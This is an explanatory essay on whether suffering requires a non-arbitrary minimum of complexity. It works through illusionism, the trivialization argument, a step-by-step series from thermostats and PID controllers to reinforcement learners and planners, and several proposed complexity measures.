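# Is there a non-arbitrary minimum complexity for suffering?

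## What problem is a complexity threshold meant to solve?

Hardly anyone disputes that a person passing a kidney stone suffers, that a dog with a broken leg suffers, and that a brick does not. People do disagree about insects, robots and computer programs, and the answer depends largely on what suffering is. On a functional account, a state is suffering because of its causes, its effects and its relations to the system's other states. An advantage of this account is that one can look for suffering in an unfamiliar creature or machine by studying how it works. However, thermostats and very small learning programs contain states that seem to do the same things on a tiny scale, and few people believe that a thermostat suffers. Defenders of functional accounts often reply that a system has to be complex enough before any of its states counts as suffering. Critics answer that simple and complex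 systems form a smooth series, so any cutoff is arbitrary.

### Illusionism and the badness of pain

The difficulty is greatest for illusionists, who have given up the most familiar way of excluding the thermostat. In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed that an organism has conscious states if there is something it is like to be that organism. Many philosophers have since held that experiences have phenomenal properties, which are qualities, such as the awfulness of a pain, that only the subject can know and that no description of causes and effects captures. Illusionists hold that experience only seems to have these properties and really consists of functional and representational states. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) attributes this appearance to the way the brain monitors itself. On his account, a stimulus sets off a huge wave of adjustments in attention,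 expectation, motivation and emotion. Other brain systems track these adjustments and form a model of them that leaves out so much that the subject comes to believe in a single, simple inner quality.

The philosopher Galen Strawson objects that if illusionism were true, there would be no suffering at all, and nobody would ever have caused anyone pain. Frankish thinks the objection confuses a thing with a theory of it. Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures, and biologists gave up the idea of a vital force without denying that people were alive. Someone who gets punched on the nose enters a state he dislikes very much. Both sides can call that state pain, but they disagree about its nature. *Can brains suffer?*, a short essay from the same standpoint, adds that pain, terror and grief are real functional states, and that an illusionist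 can still think gratuitous suffering is bad.

François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, has a subtler worry. He imagines Piotr, who wakes every night to an hour of the worst pain conceivable, cannot move or speak while it lasts, and has forgotten it by morning. Most people judge that hour to be very bad, and Kammerer thinks this is because of how it feels. He then imagines a twin whose state is functionally identical but has no phenomenal properties. If phenomenal properties would be bad in themselves, it would be an amazing coincidence if the two hours were exactly equally bad. Illusionists, who think all actual pain is like the twin's, might then have to revise their view of how bad pain is.

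Frankish replies that the comparison is skewed by how people imagine the two cases. To imagine Piotr, they recall a terrible pain of their own and add a theoretical claim about its nature. To imagine the twin, they combine a few large-scale states, such as desires and judgements, and rightly find the result less bad. But the functional structure of real pain is hugely complex, and nobody has more than a sketch of it. If illusionism is true, anyone who could imagine the twin's state in full would be imagining the same thing they recalled for Piotr.

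On Frankish's account, the badness of pain lies in how it affects the sufferer, with no further inner quality behind those effects. Severe pain brings a sense that part of the body is being harmed. It seizes attention, disturbs thought, creates an overwhelming desire for relief, and leaves the sufferer anxious and helpless.

The thermostat is a harder case for an illusionist than for a philosopher who believes in phenomenal properties. The latter can say that a machine feels nothing even if it does everything pain does. For an illusionist, if the machine lacks something that a person with a burnt hand has, that must be a further functional or representational feature, and the illusionist has to say which one. Frankish sets no threshold. He holds that consciousness comes in many graded forms, the simplest of which people would hesitate to call consciousness, and he would rather ask how to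 care about a creature than whether to care about it.

### The trivialization problem

Seeing the difficulty requires a functional account definite enough to apply to a particular device. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) takes a well-known definition of pain from Zimmermann, who in 1986 defined it as "an aversive sensory experience caused by actual or potential injury" which sets off protective reactions, results in learned avoidance and may modify the behaviour typical of the species. An illusionist has to explain "experience", so the explanation cannot use the word. Removing it leaves roughly this: a state is suffering if it registers harm to the system, drives the system to escape or end that harm, and changes later behaviour so that the system avoids the same harm in future. Most defenders of functional accounts would want to add to this,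 and many would distinguish suffering from mere pain, but the bare version is useful because we can check it clause by clause.

A thermostat is the standard example of a controller, a device or program that measures something, compares it with a target and acts on the result. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, point out that a thermostat can be described as a network of two neurons, with a sensory neuron feeding an output neuron that works the heater switch. An ordinary wall thermostat meets at most the first two clauses, because it has no memory. It would have one if it stored a single number, the time at which the heating comes on, and moved that time five minutes earlier whenever the room was still cold at seven o'clock. Each cold morning would then make the next one less likely.

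1. A state is suffering if it registers harm to the system, drives the system to end or escape that harm, and changes later behaviour so as to avoid it.
2. When the room is too cold, the learning thermostat enters a state that registers the departure from its target, turns on the heating and brings forward the next day's start.
3. So the learning thermostat suffers when the room is too cold.
4. But thermostats do not suffer, and it is absurd to suppose that they do.
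5. So the account in step 1 is false, or at least leaves something out.

The trivialization problem is the objection that some devices satisfy a functional account of suffering even though they are so simple that calling them sufferers seems absurd. It follows an argument about consciousness in general that Shevlin (2015) set out in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*. If a theory holds that a certain mechanism is sufficient for conscious states, and a programmer can build a simple system that has the mechanism but is not conscious, then the theory is false. Shevlin offers this as a conditional challenge because, for most theories, nobody has yet specified the mechanism closely enough to show that such a simple system could have it.

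Very simple systems can meet some theories' criteria for consciousness. Integrated information theory measures consciousness by a quantity called phi. In 2014, the mathematician Scott Aaronson showed that a large array of XOR gates, which are among the most elementary circuits in a computer, can have an arbitrarily high phi if the gates are wired in a certain simple pattern. Herzog and colleagues found small networks that satisfy several other theories. If consciousness requires only recurrent processing, in which signals loop back to where they came from, two neurons connected to each other are enough. Seven neurons are enough for a theory based on stable resonance between competing neurons.

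These examples concern consciousness, but the same reasoning applies to suffering, even though a being might be conscious without ever suffering. The reasoning is a problem for anyone, illusionist or not, who thinks that performing some function is sufficient for consciousness or suffering.

### Three ways out

One can accept the result and deny that it is absurd. Tomasik does so for reinforcement learners, programs that adjust their choice of action in response to numerical rewards and penalties. He notes that reinforcement learning itself produces avoidance and changed behaviour, and that protective reactions need only an internal state that represents injury and triggers a response. He concludes that present-day programs of this kind have "a very small but nonzero degree of ethical importance", because he thinks sentience comes in degrees that depend on how many operations relevant to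 wellbeing a mind runs and how complex they are. Giulio Tononi, who devised integrated information theory, similarly granted that Aaronson's array would be conscious.

Others would rather add requirements to the role in step 1 so that the thermostat no longer qualifies. They could use the reactions Frankish lists, such as having one's attention seized or train of thought disturbed, since a thermostat has no attention or thoughts. They could also require that the harm be to the system itself. A cold room doesn't damage the thermostat, and the target temperature is a goal of whoever set the dial.

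A close relative of this move keeps the wording of the account and disputes step 2. Shevlin imagines a programmer who tries to satisfy the higher-order thought theory, on which a state is conscious if its subject has a thought about it. She connects a camera to a processor and adds a monitoring unit that records which state the processor is in. A defender of the theory can answer that such a record is not a thought. In the same way one might say that a temperature reading does not really "register harm". (Shevlin also describes theorists who would confine their theory to human beings, which leaves open the question of what else is conscious.)

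The remaining response is the threshold view, on which a state counts as suffering only in a system that has at least a minimum of complexity or of some specified capacity. This view can leave the role of suffering unchanged. The thermostat's state plays that role, but it doesn't count as suffering because the thermostat falls below the minimum. *Complexity is a cop-out*, an essay whose author leans towards illusionism, opens by asking whether it is wrong to leave the windows open in winter against the thermostat's "preference". It gives the usual reply that the device is not complex enough to be a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake.

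Scientists have proposed similar thresholds for consciousness. Herzog and colleagues describe proposals that consciousness emerges once a brain exceeds a certain number of neurons, or once its connections reach a certain complexity. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) still lists size and complexity among the additions that theorists propose when confronted with a tiny network.

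Enriching the role and setting a threshold can look alike, particularly when the threshold concerns a capacity such as memory or planning. But enriching the role adds another thing that the state must do, while a threshold requires enough of something that systems can have more or less of. The charge of arbitrariness applies to how much is required.

### "Perhaps a little arbitrary"

David Chalmers's *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* makes an early version of the charge. Lloyd, also a philosopher, had tried to reduce the information processing behind conscious experience to its simplest elements. He settled on connectionist networks, which are programs built from simple linked units. One of his examples was NETtalk, a network that captures distinctions among the sounds of English. Chalmers objects that Lloyd stopped too soon and could also have asked what it is like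 to be a thermostat. He calls stopping at a small network faint-hearted and "perhaps a little arbitrary as well".

Chalmers then shows how well a thermostat meets Lloyd's own conditions. Like a network, it takes an input, transforms it and produces an output. One can interpret it as representing the temperature, just as one can interpret NETtalk as representing the world of English phonetics. It also captures the most important distinction in its domain, between hot and cold, as NETtalk does with the important distinctions in phonetics. Unlike NETtalk, it lacks distributed representation, in which the same units carry several pieces of information at once. Chalmers suggests that a network of two units, a "superthermostat", might have even that, but he doubts that experience requires it. He thinks a creature so damaged that it could tell only hot from cold would still have a simple kind of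 experience.

The more demanding criteria do not help much either. Requiring the ability to report one's experience would exclude dogs and cats. The ability to think about one's own mental states seems to belong to reflection, and a dog might see things without having it. The remaining criterion is that a system makes certain discriminations and uses the information to control its behaviour, and a very simple system can do that.

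Chalmers, who is not an illusionist, thinks that a model of processing, however large, leaves unexplained why there is any experience, so adding complexity does not help. Illusionists reject this conclusion, but the objection to Lloyd does not depend on it. The objection requires only that, by Lloyd's own standards, a network of five units and a device with one differ too little to justify stopping at five.

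The word "arbitrary" covers two complaints in the commentary. The first is about position. In a series of systems from the thermostat up to a human being, why draw the line at one point rather than one step further on? This placement question leads towards the sorites paradox, the ancient puzzle of how many grains make a heap. The second complaint is about why complexity should matter. Chalmers says that the suggestion that experience arises from "sufficient complexity" "simply slides over the problem". Life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction require it. If consciousness requires complexity too, that will be because complexity makes some further function possible, and that function needs to be identified. Applied to suffering, this becomes the grounding question of why the property that marks the line should matter morally at all. Without an answer, a threshold may only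 rename the trivialization problem.

Herzog and colleagues combine two independent questions when they ask which exact degree of complexity is sufficient for consciousness "and why". *Complexity is a cop-out* shows the difference with the example of Helmut, who grew up among blue-eyed people. When he meets someone with brown eyes, he disregards that person's welfare because everyone he has so far believed to matter had blue eyes. Helmut could make his line as exact as anyone liked by specifying a wavelength, but he has given no reason why eye colour should bear on whose welfare counts.

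We could also answer the grounding question without locating the threshold. Suppose someone showed that suffering matters because the sufferer wants relief, and that a state without this want is no misfortune for anybody. We still wouldn't know how much of the machinery of wanting a system needs before it wants anything, or whether a worm has enough of it. Similarly, biologists can say what the complexity of living things is for, but they still argue about whether viruses are alive.

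## How smooth is the series from thermostats to learning agents?

The placement question assumes a series of systems with no natural stopping place, but critics of thresholds seldom describe such a series step by step. Chalmers compared a network of five units with a device that has one unit. Heating controls allow a much finer comparison, because an engineer can improve a thermostat by adding one part at a time, and programs that learn from reward use closely related equations.

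### From a switch to a planner

Suppose it is 0° outside and the temperature T of a room follows this equation:

T′ = −0.1(T − 0) + 4u

T′ is the rate at which the room's temperature T changes, in degrees per hour, and u is the heater's power, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). The room loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the air outside, and the heater at full power adds four degrees an hour. The target is 20°, and the error e is 20 − T. At 20° the room loses two degrees an hour, so keeping it there takes half power.

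The simplest thermostat is a switch that turns the heater on (u = 1) when the error is above zero and off (u = 0) otherwise. Near the target of 20°, the room warms by two degrees an hour with the heater on and cools at the same rate with it off, so the temperature zigzags across the target.

Proportional control sets the heater's power u in proportion to the error e, the number of degrees the room is below its target, so u = K·e. With K = 0.2, a room one degree too cold gets 20% power, and a room five or more degrees too cold gets full power. The temperature stops zigzagging, but it never reaches 20°, because at 20° the error would be zero and so would the heating. It settles where the heater replaces the heat lost, at 0.1T = 0.8(20 − T), or 17.8°, about 2.2° short. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives the general rule that the remaining error is the target divided by 1 + K·P(0),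 where P(0) is how far constant full power would eventually warm the room, in this case 40°. A larger K shrinks the shortfall but never removes it.

Two further terms take account of past errors and of the direction in which the error is moving:

u = K·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·e′

The integral term adds up past errors, so a room that stays too cold gets more and more heat. The sum stops growing when the error reaches zero and the integral term supplies the necessary half power by itself. If the temperature outside then falls to −5°, the error reappears and the sum grows until the term supplies 62.5% power. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. If the room is one degree too cold but warming at two degrees an hour, a controller with K = 0.2 and Kd = 0.05 gets 10% power from the proportional and derivative terms together, instead of 20% from the proportional term alone. The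 proportional term alone would supply that 10% for the error expected a quarter of an hour later. Engineers call a controller with proportional, integral and derivative terms a PID controller. Åström and Murray quote a survey of refineries, chemical works and paper mills in which 97% of regulatory controllers were of this type.

The next system learns from reward. Let it decide each morning when the heating should start, and give it an hourly reward r, a negative number that reflects how cold the room was and how much fuel the heater burned. For each situation s, such as a cold room at six o'clock, the program stores a value V(s), which estimates all the reward still to come. An hour later the situation is s′, and the program computes the reward-prediction error:

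δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The factor γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose r = −3, V(s′) = −10 and V(s) = −8. Then δ = −3 − 9 + 8 = −4, so the hour went worse than predicted. The program corrects V(s) by a fraction of δ, called the learning rate. If that fraction is 0.1, V(s) moves from −8 to −8.4. The program also keeps a similar number for each action it could take in each situation, corrects those numbers the same way, and prefers actions with higher numbers. Tomasik points out that brief bursts of dopamine in the midbrains of animals closely match δ.

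A learner of this kind only becomes more inclined to do what has worked before. A planner also has a model, a record of what each action tends to lead to, and uses it to work out the results of an action before taking it. *Reliance on model-based and model-free control in obesity* gives the usual formula for combining the two:

value of an action = ω × (planned value) + (1 − ω) × (learned value)

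The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the learned values are −6 for starting the heating at five and −9 for starting at six. Because the forecast is mild, the planner computes −8 for five and −5 for six. With ω at 0 the program starts at five, and with ω at 1 it starts at six. The combined values change smoothly as ω increases, but the decision flips when ω passes 0.5.

People seem to combine planning and simple reward learning in this way. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 volunteers play about 200 rounds of a game. In each round, the player chose between two options, which led to one of two second stages, where another choice could win money. Each option led to its usual stage 70% of the time. After landing on the unusual stage and winning, a player using simple reward learning would tend to repeat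 the first choice, while a player who planned would tend to switch, because the other option led more often to the stage where the money was. The volunteers' choices showed both tendencies, and the median weight on planning was 39%. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, a region that many researchers had associated with δ alone. *Combined model-free and model-sensitive reinforcement learning in non-human primates* applies the same kind of formula to monkeys.

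### Turning up each part from zero

Each new part has a number that sets how strongly it affects the system's behavior. When that number is zero, the system behaves exactly like the previous one in the series.

| New part | Number that controls it | Behaviour at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional response | 1/K, the range of temperatures over which the power falls from full to nothing | The heater is a plain switch |
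| Sum of past errors | Ki | Past errors have no effect |
| Anticipation | Kd | The direction of change has no effect |
| Learning | Learning rate | Stored values never move, and the start time stays as set |
| Planning | ω | Learned values alone decide |

With K = 0.2, the power falls from full to zero over five degrees. With K = 1000, it falls over a thousandth of a degree, and hardly anyone could tell the device from a switch. An engineer could build any number of devices intermediate between those in any two rows of the table.

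The equations for controllers and learners belong to the same family, although the move from one to the other looks like the largest in the series. Bedaywi, Rakhsha and Farahmand (2024), in *PID Accelerated Temporal Difference Algorithms*, build on earlier work that treats a learner's stored values as the thing to be controlled and its prediction error as the error signal. Value iteration, the calculation from which this kind of learning derives, adds the whole expected error to the stored values each round, which makes it a proportional controller with a gain of 1. Bedaywi and colleagues added integral and derivative terms to the version that learns from experience, and showed that it can learn faster with well-chosen gains. Setting the extra gains to zero restores the ordinary learner. Researchers have also proposed PID controllers as models of how people adapt what they have learned, according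 to *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*.

A thermostat and a learner can use similar equations to correct different things. The thermostat's controller heats the room to remove the difference between the room's temperature and the set temperature, whereas the learner changes its prediction to reduce δ, the mismatch between that prediction and what followed.

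### A jump at zero

The room under proportional control settled 2.2° below its 20° target. Adding an integral term, however small its gain, eventually removes the shortfall. If the room settled at a constant temperature below 20°, the error would be constant and positive, so the sum of past errors would keep growing. The heater's power would grow with it, so the room could not stay at that temperature.

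How long this takes depends on the gain. Under Åström and Murray's formula for simple systems of this type, the outcome depends on the roots of s² + 0.9s + 4Ki = 0. Whenever Ki is positive, both roots have negative real parts, so the error dies away. With Ki = 0.01, the remaining error halves about every 15 hours. With Ki = 0.001, each halving takes six and a half days, and with Ki = 0.000001, it takes almost 18 years.

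A parameter can therefore change continuously while an ability appears all at once. A controller reaches its target with any integral gain above zero, but never with a gain of zero. The size of the step from zero also depends on how one describes it. The textbook chapter *PID Control* describes integral action mainly by a time constant, K/Ki, which is infinite when there is no integral term. The gain of one in a million corresponds to a time constant of 200,000 hours, which is still infinitely far from having no integral action.

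But this jump occurs only if the stored sum doesn't leak. If it leaks away at 1% an hour, the final temperature changes smoothly as the gain increases from zero. A gain of 0.0001 leaves the room 2.13° short, and a gain of 0.01 leaves it 0.41° short. Living cells have leaks of this kind. *(Im)Perfect robustness and adaptation of metabolic networks* describes a simulated cell in which the store is an enzyme that may break down faster when there is more of it. After a 20% change in one reaction rate, the enzyme settled at a new level. Two other quantities in the cell returned exactly to their earlier levels when there was no leak, but ended 3% and 4% away when there was a moderate one. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect recovery may be extremely rare in cells and that near-perfect recovery might serve them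 well enough.

Some jumps survive such imperfections. Åström and Murray also describe a system that responds more sluggishly than the room. Under proportional control, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17%, with more oscillation each time, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable. Their equation implies that a small disturbance halves about every 166 units of time at a gain of 7.9 and doubles in about the same time at 8.1. The rate of growth passes smoothly through zero, but the system returns to rest only at gains below 8. A slightly different system would still have a jump, at a slightly different gain.

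### What a sorites argument needs

The puzzle about the heap works even without continuity, because removing one grain of sand seems too small a change to turn a heap into something else. To run the same argument about suffering, a critic needs a clear case at each end of the series, and neighbouring systems that differ very little in whatever suffering depends on.

Small changes in a coefficient do not guarantee the first of these. Suppose someone holds that only a system that can plan can suffer. Raising ω from zero to one millionth hardly alters what the program does, but the program now contains a complete planner, with a model of the house and a routine for predicting what will happen. The weight sets how much the planner influences the decision, so a volunteer with a planning weight of 39% in the experiment by Daw and colleagues did not have 39% of an ability to plan.

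The critic can answer by building the planner in small steps. The first version would remember one consequence of one action, the next would remember two, and later ones would look two hours ahead instead of one. The first step does add something new, but few defenders of a threshold would want to draw the line there. They want to exclude the thermostat, and a program that remembers a single consequence seems hardly a better candidate for suffering. They would more likely say that suffering takes a good deal of planning. But among systems that can all plan to some extent, neighbours differ only slightly, and the critic can ask why the line falls between one pair and not the next. The appearance of a new function therefore gives the defender a clear line only at the first step, where it is of little use, unless there is a change further up like the onset of instability at a gain of 8.

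It is also unclear whether the simpler systems lack a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having one. They define a good regulator as a system that, given a suitable start, forever keeps conditions within a range the observer counts as good, such as room temperatures between 19° and 25°. The observer then treats each internal state of the regulator as a belief that the surroundings are in one of the conditions that can occur with that state while regulation continues. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs change with each new reading as a reasoner's would if the reasoner knew how the surroundings worked and was allowed to forget things.

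The theorem covers even a doorstop, but a doorstop has only one internal state, so its one belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, and they expect many systems to fall somewhere between. An on-off thermostat with two internal states could have at most two beliefs. This very small step from the doorstop seems to help the critic, but the thermostat can't use either belief to work out what would happen if the heater stayed off, as a planner would with its model. Virgo and colleagues add that the observer has to choose both the regulator's goal and the interpretation. A thermostat can have a model in their sense without having even a small amount of the planner's ability.

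A more basic weakness of the heating series is that it ends with a program that plans when to turn on the heating, which is not a clear case of suffering. Most people would say that none of the systems described so far can suffer, so if there is a line, it probably lies beyond them. Nobody can yet write down the equations that would extend the series from a small planner to a mouse.

### Unconscious parents and conscious children

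Tomasik's argument about that stretch is evolutionary. If sentience had appeared suddenly at some point in the animal kingdom, he says, completely unconscious parents would have had a child who grew up fully conscious. But children differ only a little from their parents, and small changes in a brain's structure do not usually transform how it works. He adds that the brains of living animals span many degrees of complexity, and that neuroscientists have found no species whose brain works very differently from those slightly simpler than it. Most abilities once thought unique to humans also appear to some degree in other animals. He therefore thinks it implausible that brains go through a sudden change like ice turning to water, and concludes that sentience developed roughly continuously.

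The family in this argument is hard to believe partly because it goes from no consciousness to full consciousness in one generation. Someone who thinks there was a first conscious animal can suppose its consciousness was faint and occasional. That animal might have differed from its parents as little as a thermostat with an integral gain of one in a million differs from a thermostat with none.

Small inherited differences can also have large effects. Some children with congenital insensitivity to pain cannot feel pain because both of their copies of a single gene are faulty. Their parents, who each have one working copy, feel pain normally. This counterexample is limited because the children have lost a capacity their ancestors had, and the fault lies mainly in the nerves that carry pain signals to the brain. A complicated new capacity probably takes many generations to develop. Still, genetic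 similarity between parents and children does not settle how much they differ in a particular respect.

Tomasik's claim about neighbouring species is harder to assess. Today's species are not successive stages of one lineage, and the ancestors that connected them are extinct. Some gaps between living animals are wide, such as the one between sponges, which have no neurons, and jellyfish, which have networks of them. Researchers can also miss a break by measuring the wrong thing. Someone who recorded only the final errors in Åström and Murray's sluggish system, at gains of 1, 2 and 5, would see steady improvement and have no reason to expect trouble at 8. Neuroscientists looking for a break between species would need to know which feature of brain activity matters, and theories of consciousness disagree about that.

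The order of the heating series also differs from the order of evolution. Bacteria that swim towards food react when the concentration of a chemical changes, then return to their usual behaviour even if the concentration stays at its new level. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* reports that Yi and colleagues traced this to an integral feedback loop. These bacteria have no nervous system, yet they have a function that the thermostat acquires only in its third version, so a later step in the heating series need not be closer to a brain.

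The growth of a single human being makes a better series for the critic than the heating series, because it has clear cases at both ends. Everyone starts as one cell, which almost nobody believes can suffer, and most people later suffer a good deal. Development is also continuous in time, without the missing ancestors of an evolutionary series. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who argues that there is no time at which consciousness first exists in a foetus, because the word refers to many different phenomena. Continuity in time doesn't rule out rapid changes during development, however, and whether any of them brings suffering is a question about the brain.

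### Does a smooth series imply a trace of suffering?

Even if the critics are right that there is no jump anywhere between the thermostat and a human being, it would not follow that the thermostat suffers a little, because a quantity can vary continuously and still be exactly zero over part of its range. For example, the power of a heater under proportional control rises smoothly from zero as the room cools below 20°, but at 23° the heater is completely off. Similarly, Latin changed into Italian so gradually that parents and children could always talk to each other, but Cicero spoke no Italian.

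Tomasik (2017) says in *Machine Sentience and Robot Rights* that a thermostat might have "an extremely tiny degree of consciousness", because it detects the temperature and acts to keep it steady. This conclusion depends on what he thinks "consciousness" means. He regards consciousness, like intelligence, as a loose concept that applies more strongly as a system gains abilities such as planning, learning from reward and modelling itself, so a rudimentary version of one such ability is enough for the concept to apply very weakly. However, he also says that trivially simple planning or self-reflection seems to lack much of the detail that people care about in their own case. Someone who thinks this detail is essential to suffering could accept his whole argument from evolution and still say that the thermostat does not suffer at all.

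## What could "complex enough" measure?

Even if suffering is exactly zero over the lower part of the series, "complex enough" has no definite meaning until someone names the quantity that has to be large enough. That quantity could be general complexity, such as the number of parts in a system or the length of its blueprint, or a particular capacity, such as memory, attention or self-monitoring.

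Either way, the threshold has to exclude devices like the learning thermostat, which have states that play the role of suffering on the bare functional account. A measure can't do this if an engineer can raise the thermostat's score past any threshold without making it a better candidate for suffering.

### Complexity in general

The most general measure is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces a system's complete design. A million zeros have a short description because a program can print zero a million times, while a million random digits have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. The learning thermostat's program might fit into a few hundred bytes. If an engineer added a megabyte of random code that never runs, the thermostat would heat the room exactly as before, but its shortest description would be about eight million bits long.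 By this measure, it would be more complex than a 50-kilobyte program that can plan.

One could instead measure the length of the shortest program that produces the same behaviour, which would ignore the padding. But a heater that follows a list of eight million random on-and-off settings would also need a very long program, because the list has no pattern that would shorten it. The length also depends on the programming language. In a language with a single command for "plan", a planner could have a shorter program than a thermostat. Mathematicians can often ignore this because changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount. For small devices, though, that amount may exceed the difference in length between a thermostat's program and a planner's.

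Counting parts seems more concrete, but a machine can have many parts and still do something very simple. The cartoonist Rube Goldberg drew machines that do simple jobs through needlessly long chains of events. In a thermostat of this kind, cold air might shrink a metal strip, which releases a marble, which rolls down a chute and tips a bucket, and so on for fifty steps until the heater switches on. Counting only working parts wouldn't exclude this machine, because the heater stays off if any step fails. Counting possible states has a similar problem. Three hundred light switches in a box, connected to nothing, have about 10^90 possible combinations of positions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

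Perhaps complexity should be measured by counting neurons. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to the neighbours on its left and right. They see no obvious reason why this chain should be more capable of consciousness than a chain of three. But simple connections can support complicated processing, which weakens their example. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that a row of on-off cells, each reacting only to itself and its two neighbours, can carry out any computation if the row is long enough and starts in the right pattern. Doerig and colleagues avoid this problem with a network of millions of neurons that all do the same thing and so behave like a single neuron. Running the wire from the thermostat's sensor through such a network would give the thermostat millions of neurons but no new abilities.

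Robert Freitas proposed a measure in 1984 that corrects for size. Tomasik gives its formula:

SQ = log₁₀(I/M)

The "sentience quotient" (SQ) is log10(I/M), where I is the rate at which a brain processes information, in bits per second, and M is its mass in kilograms. Suppose a human brain weighs 1.4 kg and processes 10^13 bits a second. Its quotient is then 12.9. A one-gram thermostat chip that checks the temperature a hundred million times a second, at a hundred bits a check, processes 10^10 bits a second and has a quotient of 13. Counting a one-kilogram steel case as part of the device lowers its quotient to 10.

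None of these measures captures how the parts of a system affect each other. In 1998 Giulio Tononi and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman proposed one that does, called neural complexity. One first looks for a functional cluster, a group of neurons that interact strongly with each other and only weakly with the rest, then divides it in two and calculates how many bits of information the state of one side gives about the other. The score is the sum of the average results for each size of division, from one neuron against the rest to an even split.

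For example, a hundred on-off neurons that fire independently score zero. If they always fire and rest together, the two sides of each division share one bit, and the total is 50. The score can't exceed 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275, and to get near that limit the neurons would have to depend on one another without all doing the same thing. This measure is much closer to what people usually mean by complexity, since random systems and uniform ones both score low for their size.

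Herzog and colleagues nevertheless construct a high-scoring network of nine neurons, in three groups of three with very weak connections between the groups. Each neuron stores p bits. The neurons in a group all set their first bit to the majority value, which takes 100 milliseconds. They then do the same for each remaining bit, taking half as long each time, so they finish all p bits within 200 milliseconds, however large p is. After that, the state of any one neuron gives p bits of information about the other two in its group. When p is 2,000, three neurons score higher than a hundred on-off neurons can.

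Real neurons could not do this, because from the eighth bit onwards each vote would have less than a millisecond, which is shorter than a typical nerve impulse. But an electronic circuit that took a nanosecond per vote could settle 200 million bits in the same 200 milliseconds. On a functional account, there is no reason to treat circuits differently from neurons.

| Measure | Padded thermostat | Ten billion neurons firing together | Nine-neuron network |
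|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest description | About 8 million bits | A few sentences | A few sentences |
| Number of parts | About 8 million, mostly memory cells | 10 billion | 9 |
| Sentience quotient | 13 on the fast chip | The same as for one of its neurons | The same as for one of its neurons |
| Neural complexity | Low, because the padding never changes | 5 billion bits | 2,000 bits in each group |

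No single ranking of these three systems fits every row, and none of them plausibly suffers. Anyone who wants a cutoff therefore has to choose a measure first, and that choice largely settles which systems pass. Herzog and colleagues do not dismiss complexity, since two networks with the same number of neurons can behave trivially or intricately depending on their connections. But they ask "with which mathematical norm" it should be determined. They also point out that intricate behaviour is easy to produce, since three neurons, each following a single equation, can settle into a steady state, oscillate or behave chaotically.

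A measure could exclude the random code and the marbles by counting only complexity that contributes to something relevant, such as the ways a bad state affects attention and memory. But it would no longer measure complexity in general, because someone would have to decide which functions are relevant.

### Capacities in a handful of neurons

Theories of consciousness offer many candidates for the relevant function. According to the small network argument, for each theory, some very small network meets the criterion, although hardly anyone would call it conscious. Herzog and colleagues apply the argument to the leading theories of the time.

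Some evidence supports the recurrence criterion, which two neurons can meet. Experiments suggest that people stop consciously seeing a stimulus when the signals that loop back are suppressed. The seven-neuron network is a minimal version of Stephen Grossberg's theory of resonance, in which competing neurons and their inputs reinforce each other until one pattern wins and holds steady for a few hundred milliseconds. It has three competing neurons, three input neurons and perhaps one more to control vigilance. However, Grossberg claims only that all conscious states are resonant, so the network is a counterexample to a stronger theory than his, one in which all resonant states are conscious.

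If synchronized firing were enough for consciousness, three connected neurons firing in step would be conscious, and if a loop of perception and action were enough, the two-neuron thermostat would be too. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, who defend a perception-action theory, add that consciousness requires attention and planning. For example, a driver may handle the car automatically and become conscious of a road sign only when he has to think about his route. Herzog and colleagues reply that a second small group of neurons can supply attention through one extra input. Cognitive ability doesn't seem to be enough for consciousness, since a pocket calculator works out the square root of 2 better than most people, presumably without being conscious. Herzog and colleagues do not build a small network that plans, but a planner that remembers one consequence of one action would not need to be large.

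Requiring all these features together would not help much. Even if no neuron served two purposes, the networks for recurrence, resonance, synchrony and the thermostat's loop would total only 14 neurons (2 + 7 + 3 + 2), and attention would add a few more. Someone would still have to connect them into one working system, but a few dozen neurons could meet the requirement, so it would hardly reassure anyone worried about thermostats.

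The argument doesn't rule out that these features are necessary. Herzog and colleagues think they often are, and that a sufficient condition would combine them with something still missing. A defender of a threshold who agrees can't supply the missing part just by requiring more of the same feature, such as recurrence among millions of neurons, because those neurons could all be doing the same thing, as in the uniform network.

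### A program with moods

Most of these networks have no state that is good or bad for them, so they are more relevant to consciousness than to suffering. Tomasik describes two simple programs that come closer. The first is meant to test the idea that consciousness is awareness of one's own internal states. It has a private variable called "mood", and it selects the action "smile" if the mood is "happy" and "cry" if it is "sad". The program nominally checks its own emotional state, but making a decision based on an internal variable is among the most basic operations in programming. Tomasik would not call the program appreciably conscious.

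His second example is a robot modelled on global workspace theory. On this theory, information processed unconsciously in the brain competes for attention, and what wins becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to other systems, such as those for memory and decision-making. The robot has sensors for light, temperature and its own energy level, and gets more reward as each of these rises. It compares each reward with its past average and broadcasts the one that differs most. Suppose the reward for light is three points below average, temperature one point above, and energy two points below. The robot broadcasts the shortage of light, and the rest of the program uses this to steer it away from dark corners and towards bright windows. The robot also stores what it broadcast and can report it when asked.

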